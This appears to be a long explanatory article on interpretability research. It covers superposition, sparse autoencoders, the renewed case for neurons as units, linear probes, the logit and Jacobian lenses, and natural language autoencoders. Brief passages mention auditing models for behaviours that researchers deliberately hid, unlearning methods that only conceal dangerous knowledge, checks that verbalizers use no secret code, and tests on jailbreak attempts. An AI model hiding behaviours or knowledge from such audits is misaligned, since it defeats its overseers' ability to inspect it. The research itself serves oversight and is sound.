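Many neurons matched a concept. Bau and colleagues also rotated the layer's activation space, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons while keeping all the information in the layer. Far fewer mixtures matched a concept, so neurons seemed to be better units than arbitrary directions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts Network Dissection among several early studies that found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts.

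Some neurons, however, respond to several apparently unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. The best known is 4e:55, a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 that responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues discussed it in their influential article *Zoom In* (2020). They also described a circuit in which a car detector seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" across neurons that had other functions, and that later neurons could recover it from them.

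### How a layer could hold more features than neurons

The circuit introduced the superposition hypothesis. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons because features can be directions in its activation space rather than single neurons, and directions can overlap. Take a layer of two units whose activations can be negative, and give it three features that point 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
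B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If several features are present, the layer's activation pattern is the sum of their vectors. A later neuron reads a feature from this pattern by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction, adding the products and applying ReLU.

| Features present | Layer pattern | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
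| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature can be read perfectly when it is the only one active. Two active features interfere with each other, and three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works only if the features rarely occur together, which is true of most things a network might represent. For example, few texts mention both the Gospels and gearboxes.

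Neither unit has a meaning of its own here. The first is positive for A and negative for both B and C, so a person who studied it alone would see a mixture. Larger layers can fit far more features this way, because a space with hundreds of dimensions contains a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had a very small network store 400 features in only 30 neurons, so most of the features had to share neurons.

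If trained networks work like this, the list of things that make a neuron fire is close to arbitrary, because the network could have combined the features equally well in many other ways. Researchers would have to separate the features before they could study them.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo it. It is a second, separate network that takes the activations x of one layer, rewrites them as a longer list f of feature activations, and then reconstructs x from that list:

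f = ReLU(E·x + e)
x̂ = D·f + d

E and D are matrices of weights, e and d are lists of biases, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so the whole matrix is a dictionary of directions. There are usually many more features than neurons. Training adjusts all these numbers over a large sample of activations to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f1 + f2 + … + fm)

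The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total activity of the m features, weighted by λ. Without a penalty of this kind, many different dictionaries would reconstruct x perfectly, with no basis for choosing between them. The columns of D also need a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making f tiny and D large, a rescaling that works on any ReLU neuron, without making the features any sparser.

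The three overlapping features show why the penalty helps. When only B is present, x is (−0.5, 0.87). A dictionary containing A, B and C can represent x as B at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary with separate entries for each neuron's positive and negative sides needs two entries, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. Both reconstruct x exactly, so the lower penalty favors the first dictionary during training, even though nobody supplied the three features in advance.

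The penalty also makes the reconstruction too weak. If the autoencoder represents B at strength f, its loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the best strength is 0.9, so the reconstruction is 10% too weak. Some later versions drop the penalty and instead limit how many features can be active at once.

### Why did autoencoders replace neurons?

In 2023, attempts to interpret individual neurons in language models had poor results. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) studied a small one-layer model and described the neuron as the most natural unit of computation in a network but not a natural unit for human understanding. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) recounts that the median neuron in that study scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, Cammarata started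 a project at OpenAI that used a language model to explain neurons automatically. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Features from sparse autoencoders were much easier to describe and became the usual unit of study.

However, autoencoders copy the original network imperfectly. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually left a model predicting text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the loss on a linear scale, which hid the damage because a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks no worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Tracing a procedure through several layers would also require several autoencoders, each of which may add errors.

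Heap and colleagues showed that sparse autoencoders also produce plausible features when applied to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) discusses this result. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons.

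Structure in the text itself can explain the autoencoder result. Even with random weights, a network turns different words into different patterns, which an autoencoder can pick out and present as word detectors. These features are present in the activations, but training did not put them there and the network does nothing useful with them. A readable feature or neuron is therefore weak evidence about how a network reaches its decisions, unless researchers also show that it is missing from an untrained copy or that changing it affects the output.

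### Cammarata withdraws the evidence

By early 2026, some researchers had begun to doubt that neurons were as poor a unit of analysis as commonly believed. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace circuits (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026).

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the car-to-dog circuit in 2019 but said in an October 2026 essay that it had been misread. No later neuron takes the supposed combination of dog neurons as input, so the car signal was not hidden in them. The circuit was the only one of its kind in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata knows of no other published example.

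The dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, as cars and dogs often do, according to *推翻一切！* ("Overturning Everything!"), Gao Yunyi's (高允毅, 2026) long Chinese report on the essay. They had looked like dog neurons, and feature visualization tended to produce pictures of dogs, because the training images contain so many dogs.

The cat-and-car neuron has a similar explanation. Cammarata's team looked at what lowers the neuron's activation as well as what raises it, and found that it responds to V shapes. Fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat raise the activation, while balls, wheels and round faces lower it. The V-shape description covers much more than the two original examples. But because the team used both ends of the neuron's range to arrive at it, the fair test is whether it predicts the response to new images.

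Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, adding improvements that later architectures had introduced for reasons other than interpretability. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable.

In the small versions, neurons covered broader categories, with one car neuron replacing several specialised ones. These versions matter most for superposition, which predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated features in the same neuron. Gao Yunyi describes an extreme case where Cammarata cut a layer of 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 neurons were readable, and one that responded to curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

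Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to respond to additional, related inputs during training. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The pairing of "iy" and "do it yourself" would look arbitrary to someone who examined the neuron only at the end of training.

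#### What the 90% counts

The essay includes estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model with downloadable weights. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The ReLU neurons described so far have only one, but each neuron in many current language models computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them:

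activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to 0, so g acts as a gate on u. When g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u is 2 and about −5.7 if u is −2. When g is −3, the activation stays within 0.3 of zero for both values of u. An open gate therefore allows both strong positive and strong negative activations, and these may have different functions. A neuron with one function at each pole counts as having two clean poles, although an older study would probably have called it polysemantic.

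### Removing, describing and simulating neurons

The essay is framed as a working hypothesis. In November, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, supplied measurements from their study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, whose "experts" are sub-networks. Their paper addresses all three questions about a neuron.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to 0 on every forward pass raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so it has little effect much of the time.

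Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons have one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. For example, a neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons remain polysemantic even by this standard.

To find out when neurons fire, they had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a short description of it. Other models then had to use the descriptions:

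- Told to decide whether a neuron would fire in a passage, a model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Told to predict the activation at each token in passages where the neuron was highly active, a model recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
- Told to write text for a neuron, a model made it fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

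The 73% is the most informative of these figures because it tests a description against the neuron's effect on the model's performance. Researchers remove the neuron, put back the activations that the description predicts, and measure how much of the lost performance returns. A vague description would put activation in the wrong places and recover little. The 95% is easier to reach, because the description "Colorado" is enough to distinguish a passage about Denver from a random one. Distinguishing it from a passage about Utah would be a harder test of the description.

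### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) starts from a neuron's output. An MLP neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The activation's size and sign vary with the text, but the vector does not, so it may be simpler to describe than the many texts that trigger the neuron. Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates a model's internal vectors into tokens.

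One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Judged by its inputs, it is as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron was thought to be, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases, making the token "John" more likely. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

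Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, as the John neuron does, and it shows that a neuron can serve the same use for unrelated inputs.

They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these generally represent concepts related to that fact. A single neuron therefore rarely explains an answer, even when its own role is clear.

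The same vector can have different effects because later layers process it non-linearly. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that pushed a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each pushed the model towards one task when added alone, but towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary neurons may not. But a neuron's output also varies in strength and is always combined with the outputs of thousands of other neurons, so a label for its vector alone could miss such effects.

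The labels are useful in practice, though not always the best tool. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that neurons chosen by their inputs and outputs detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as effectively as trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. Shone and Dunlap used the neurons to study "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide it instead.

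### How much do the weak activations matter?

A 2.9% rise in the loss may be more serious than it sounds. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of just under 5% was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the training. The conversion will differ for a much larger model, but the comparison suggests that the weak activations carry useful information.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The 2.9% served as a budget, and the study counted how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to stay within it. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest also has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is about 20 times higher. The other families of dense models, which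 use all their neurons on every token, follow the same trend.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

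By these counts, a complete account of one token might have to mention a quarter of a million neurons. Such an account would be hard to read even if each neuron were easy to interpret on its own.

For Goodfire's own model, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that each token passes through, but in the same study they left alone another expert that is always on. If that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12%.

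Expert neurons may also look selective because of the tokens they receive. A component called the router assigns tokens to experts, so each expert receives tokens that are already sorted. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead and found the neurons almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models comes from the sorting. This check has not yet been done on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

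### What counts as one job?

As Cammarata acknowledges, the 90% depends on a judgement about which things belong together and how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only its strong activations gives it one function, while including the weak ones may give it three related functions. The audit's tool also used only the preceding text, so it listed some of this neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was in fact detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata regards the percentage as a rough guide, and thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more.

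But that question also leaves room for judgement. Gao Yunyi gives the example of a neuron whose associations start with yellow rapeseed flowers and spread to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Each step makes sense, but enough such steps can connect almost any two things, so calling them "related" no longer rules anything out.

The choice of text matters as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want to understand networks largely to anticipate surprising behaviour, which ordinary text may not bring out. It suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, strange tokens known to derail models, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes, as a minimum standard, that a description should predict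 the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

Other researchers doubt that the essay changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata agrees that the essay is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, since a person can know what most of the parts do without knowing how they work together.

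### Tests that would separate the two views

Superposition might also occur in the residual stream rather than in the MLP neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this because the stream has to carry the outputs of every layer in a limited number of dimensions. Linsefors argues that overlap among the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also notes that parameter decomposition found fewer working components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas heavy superposition should produce more. If this is right, neurons are good units inside an MLP, but researchers still need something like an autoencoder for the residual stream.

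The two explanations lead to different predictions about a neuron that fires on two topics. Under superposition, the pairing is largely an accident, so a second network trained from different random starting weights should pair different topics. If neurons instead come to fire on topics related to those they already fire on, similar groupings should appear each time a network is trained.

Pictures that contain both a cat and a car would also help distinguish the two explanations. In the example with three features, B and C were read at half strength when they occurred together because they interfered. If the cat-and-car neuron really represents two unrelated features, later layers should make similar errors when a cat sits in front of a car. If it detects V shapes, this interference should not occur, because the neuron represents only one feature.

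People who do not know where a grouping came from could judge whether its topics are "related". They would see sets of topics that activate a real neuron alongside sets made by shuffling topics between neurons. If they judge the shuffled sets to be related nearly as often as the real ones, the standard is too loose to support the 90% figure. Running the same procedure on an untrained network would show how much of the apparent order comes from the text. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly.

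## What does the pattern across a whole layer tell us?

In Network A, h1 is on for inputs 01, 10 and 11, so knowing that it is on is not enough to determine the answer without also knowing h2. Researchers treat the pattern across a layer either as a list of which neurons are on and off or as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron.

### Linear regions

If we know which neurons are on, we can replace ReLU with multiplication by 1 for those neurons and by 0 for the rest. Let D1 be the matrix that does this for the first hidden layer and D2 the matrix for the second:

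a1 = D1·(W1·x + b1)
a2 = D2·(W2·a1 + b2) = (D2·W2·D1·W1)·x + D2·(W2·D1·b1 + b2)

As long as the same neurons stay on, the product in front of x is a fixed matrix and the rest is a fixed list of numbers, so the second layer is an exactly linear function of the input, plus a constant. The same substitution works at any depth, but it requires the on-off states of every layer up to that point.

A first-layer neuron switches on or off where its sum crosses 0, which happens along a straight line if there are two inputs and along a flat surface if there are more. Inputs that share all their on-off states form a linear region with flat sides. Network A has three:

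| Inputs | h1 | h2 | Score y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | off | off | 0 |
| 0 < x1 + x2 ≤ 1 | on | off | x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 > 1 | on | on | 2 − x1 − x2 |

These regions explain why the expanded weights, which ignore ReLU, were misleading. Network A's weight of −1 from x1 to the output is correct in the last region but has the wrong sign in the middle one. Network B's weight of 0 is for the case where both of its hidden neurons are on, which cannot happen.

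Inputs in the same region share a formula for the score, but the network can classify them differently. The inputs (0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) both lie in Network A's middle region, but their scores are 0.4 and 1, so the network classifies the first pair as "same" and the second as "different".

Most current language models use smooth functions, so they have no exact regions of this kind. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) shows that a linear map can still reproduce such a model's prediction on a particular input, in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but a different input needs a different map.

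### Grouping inputs and spotting unfamiliar ones

The on-off list leaves out how strongly each neuron fires. Treating the activations as coordinates keeps that information and lets researchers measure how far apart two patterns are. If two inputs have nearby patterns, the layer represents them similarly.

In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) used this idea to find which images a classifier groups together. They ran many images through a network, recorded one layer and summarised each detector's activations over all positions, so that an animal's place in the picture did not matter. They then divided each detector's activations by its largest absolute value, because otherwise the distances between patterns would depend on each detector's arbitrary scale. A clustering algorithm grouped the images with similar patterns, and a person could look through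 each group for a common theme.

Clustering puts each image in at most one group, even though a picture of a zebra by a river contains stripes, an animal and water. Sparse autoencoders handle such mixtures better because they describe a pattern as a sum of several features.

Layer patterns can also show that an input is unlike the training data. A classifier assigns one of its classes even to a picture of something that was not in its training data. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) added a monitor that can output "do not know" instead. For each class, they recorded the lowest and highest activation of every neuron in a layer over the correctly classified training examples. These ranges form a box. If the network assigns a new input to a class but the input's pattern lies outside that class's box, the monitor gives a warning.

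In a two-neuron example from Henzinger and colleagues, the activations for one class range from 0.30 to 0.52 in the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 in the second. These ranges form a box. If the network assigns an input to this class but its pattern is (0.1, 0.35), which is outside the box, the monitor gives a warning. A single box can contain a lot of empty space, so they first split each class into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. An earlier monitor by Cheng and colleagues stored lists of which neurons were on or off, but it was practical only for layers with a few neurons. Later detectors often measure the distance to the nearest training patterns instead of using boxes.

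All these monitors miss an unfamiliar input if the layer produces a familiar pattern for it. The input (0.5, 0.5) is not one of the four XOR cases, but it produces the pattern (1, 0) in Network A, the same as 01, and (0, 0) in Network B, the same as 00. No monitor that checks only the hidden layer could detect that this input is unfamiliar in either network.

### Linear probes

Clustering finds whichever groups stand out in the patterns, while a probe looks for a property that a researcher has chosen. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016. A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a layer's pattern a and estimates the probability p that the property is present:

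p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(v·a + c)))

Here v holds one weight per unit and c is a bias. Researchers label a set of inputs, record the pattern for each, and adjust v and c until p matches the labels, keeping the network's own weights fixed. They then test the probe on new inputs. Alain and Bengio attached a probe to each layer of several image classifiers and found that the classes became easier to separate in deeper layers.

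In Network A, a probe can detect whether both inputs are on by checking whether h2 is above 0.5. No probe on Network B's hidden layer can detect this, however complicated it is, because 00 and 11 produce the same pattern there. The inputs contain this information and Network B's hidden layer loses it, yet the network still classifies all four cases correctly. Network B's h1 directly indicates whether only the first input is on, which no probe can detect from Network A's hidden layer because 01 and 10 produce the same pattern.

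A probe's accuracy may come from what the probe learned in its own training rather than from anything the layer computed. For example, if a layer encodes only which word it is given, a probe trained to identify parts of speech could memorise that "table" is a noun. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept the label the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

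Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. For example, a probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 70% on the control task has a selectivity of 27 points. If it scored 93% on the control task, its selectivity would be only 4 points, and we could learn little about the layer from its 97%. Hewitt and Liang found that probes with a hidden layer of their own were less selective than linear ones, which is one reason researchers still prefer linear probes.

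Even a highly selective probe shows only that the layer contains the information. The network may not use that information, as with the extra neuron h3 in Network A.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A probe tests for one property at a time, and a researcher has to choose that property in advance. Some tools for language models can translate a layer's state into words without this choice. They usually take as input the residual stream at one token after a given layer, written h below.

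The logit lens applies the model's unembedding U to this vector, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U·norm(h))

Here "norm" is the normalisation that the model applies just before the unembedding. The logit lens needs no training, and it works fairly well in late layers because each layer only adds to the stream. But it assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer, so its output is harder to interpret in earlier ones. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. According to Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this training encourages the lens to show the final answer early instead of the steps that lead to it.

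Gurnee and colleagues, at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as an alternative. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it lists how much each number in the final residual stream would change if each number in the current one changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over 1,000 prompts, over every position t in a prompt, and over the positions t′ from t onwards:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)
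J-lens(h) = softmax(U·norm(J·h))

The J-lens gives a ranked list of tokens that the current vector makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. No part of the J-lens is trained to match an output. If its matrix J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the stream, so researchers can measure how strongly h points towards "spider" and "ant" and swap the two amounts. This swap changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku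 4.5.

### Readable information that a task does not use

Gurnee and colleagues used the same kind of swap to test whether a model relies on information that the lens can read. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in various languages and set it four kinds of task. The name of the passage's language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four. The researchers then swapped its direction with that of another language. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were as follows:

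| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it does) | yes | yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to the first two kinds of task changed in nearly every trial, while the answers to the other two hardly changed. The model must have information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it evidently gets that information from another part of its activations. The word "Spanish" in the lens is an accurate reading of the layer, but it would be wrong to use it to explain why the model continues in Spanish.

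A lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the J-lens showed no character counts. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the count appeared, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that a layer lacks the information.

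### Errors in the Jacobian lens, and the J++ lens

Averaging is one source of error. In Network A, the slope of the score with respect to x1 is 1 in the middle region and −1 in the last. If a sample contained equal numbers of inputs from both regions, the average slope would be 0, and a lens built from that average would show no effect of x1.

In large models, the J-lens is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* attributes much of this to errors that build up as the calculation works backwards from the final layer. The R-lens reduces these errors by holding some quantities fixed, such as the factor by which the model normalises its activations. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows the middle step, "Japan", at layer 2, and the J-lens shows it at layer 14. When the researchers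 removed each lens's direction for the middle step in 30 such questions, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more in nearly all the models. In the smallest models, the R-lens was no better than the J-lens at finding the middle step.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built the J++ lens by combining this correction with a form of clustering. They group the activations at each layer, calculate a Jacobian for each group, and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard groups that give poor readings. The method also filters out tokens that appear for spurious reasons. In their tests, the J++ lens found the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. It still uses one linear map per layer, so effects that point in opposite directions on different inputs can cancel out.

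Attempts to replicate the original results have had mixed success. Neel Nanda replicated some of them on a model with downloadable weights, as reported in a set of invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. But *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. That study used at most 150 text sequences instead of about 1,000, and GPT-2 is far smaller than the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, so the result may show a limit of the method rather than refute it.

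The J-lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. The few tokens at the top of the list account for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations, so they leave most of the layer's pattern undescribed.

### Natural Language Autoencoders

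A Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) describes a layer's state in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a word and writes a text z about it. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the vector. Training makes the squared error as small as possible:

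loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns directly from the reconstruction error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. The verbalizer writes several texts for each vector, and training makes it more likely to produce texts like those that led to better reconstructions. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 if the reconstructions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than using the average vector every time.

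This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each. They then trained both copies on these guesses, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty that kept the verbalizer close to its original style, raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

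Several tests suggest that the texts carry information in their ordinary meaning. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so the two copies were not using a secret code. The researchers also replaced references to a rabbit with references to a mouse in a text about a poem that Claude was writing. They used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a change in the activations, and the poem's rhyme changed to match about half the time.

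The method has helped researchers find the causes of strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian well before the reply began, so the researchers looked for and found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in another language.

#### How much of the text is true?

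Individual statements in these texts are often wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A second language model answered questions about the original passage using only the NLA's text, and another checked each claim in the text against the passage.

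| Model under study | Classification questions answered correctly (%) | Claims the passage contradicts or does not support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 76.4 |

The last column is not an exact error rate, because a claim about what the model expects next may be true of the activation even if the passage doesn't support it. But some claims must be wrong. In one case, the passage gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the NLA produced Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell, which can't all be right.

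An NLA's broad claims are more reliable than its specific ones. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 64% for claims about a text's theme, 28% for claims about the people or things in it, and 24% for claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are also more likely to be true when they recur at several neighbouring tokens, so they look for repeated themes. They check any important conclusion by other means.

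Better reconstruction doesn't solve the problem of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims increased in all three models they trained. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the test itself is flawed because a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. For example, a verbalizer for Network A could write "neither input is on" for the pattern (2, 1) and "both inputs are on" for (0, 0). A reconstructor could learn this code and recover both patterns perfectly, although both descriptions are false.

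*How robust are natural language autoencoders* found something similar in practice. It trained one NLA in the usual way and started another on deliberately false statements. The second scored 0.68 on reconstruction, against 0.70 for the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that the false statements still usually quoted the last token of the passage correctly, and this part of the text matters most for reconstruction. Another experiment added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting text, and the verbalizer dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. Training on reconstruction therefore removes statements that don't help recover the activation, but it can keep false statements that do.

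#### Attempts to make the text more accurate

Lek and colleagues changed the training objective because squared error can fail to reward correct information. Under squared error, the reconstructor's best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit a text. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The text "it is horizontal" correctly rules out two of these, but the other two still average to (0, 0), so the verbalizer gets no reward for it. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. The text then helps by ruling out vertical directions that the noisy copy alone might suggest. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while slowing the growth in unsupported claims.

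Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, instead had another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Using this reward only for the last 50 training steps made the texts substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague. They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, which helped it find information clearest in earlier layers.

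*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also assesses each claim separately, and compares the reconstructor with newly trained linear probes for reading the same activation. A probe can check a claim only if someone has made labelled examples for it, but it does not depend on a shared code learned by the verbalizer and reconstructor.

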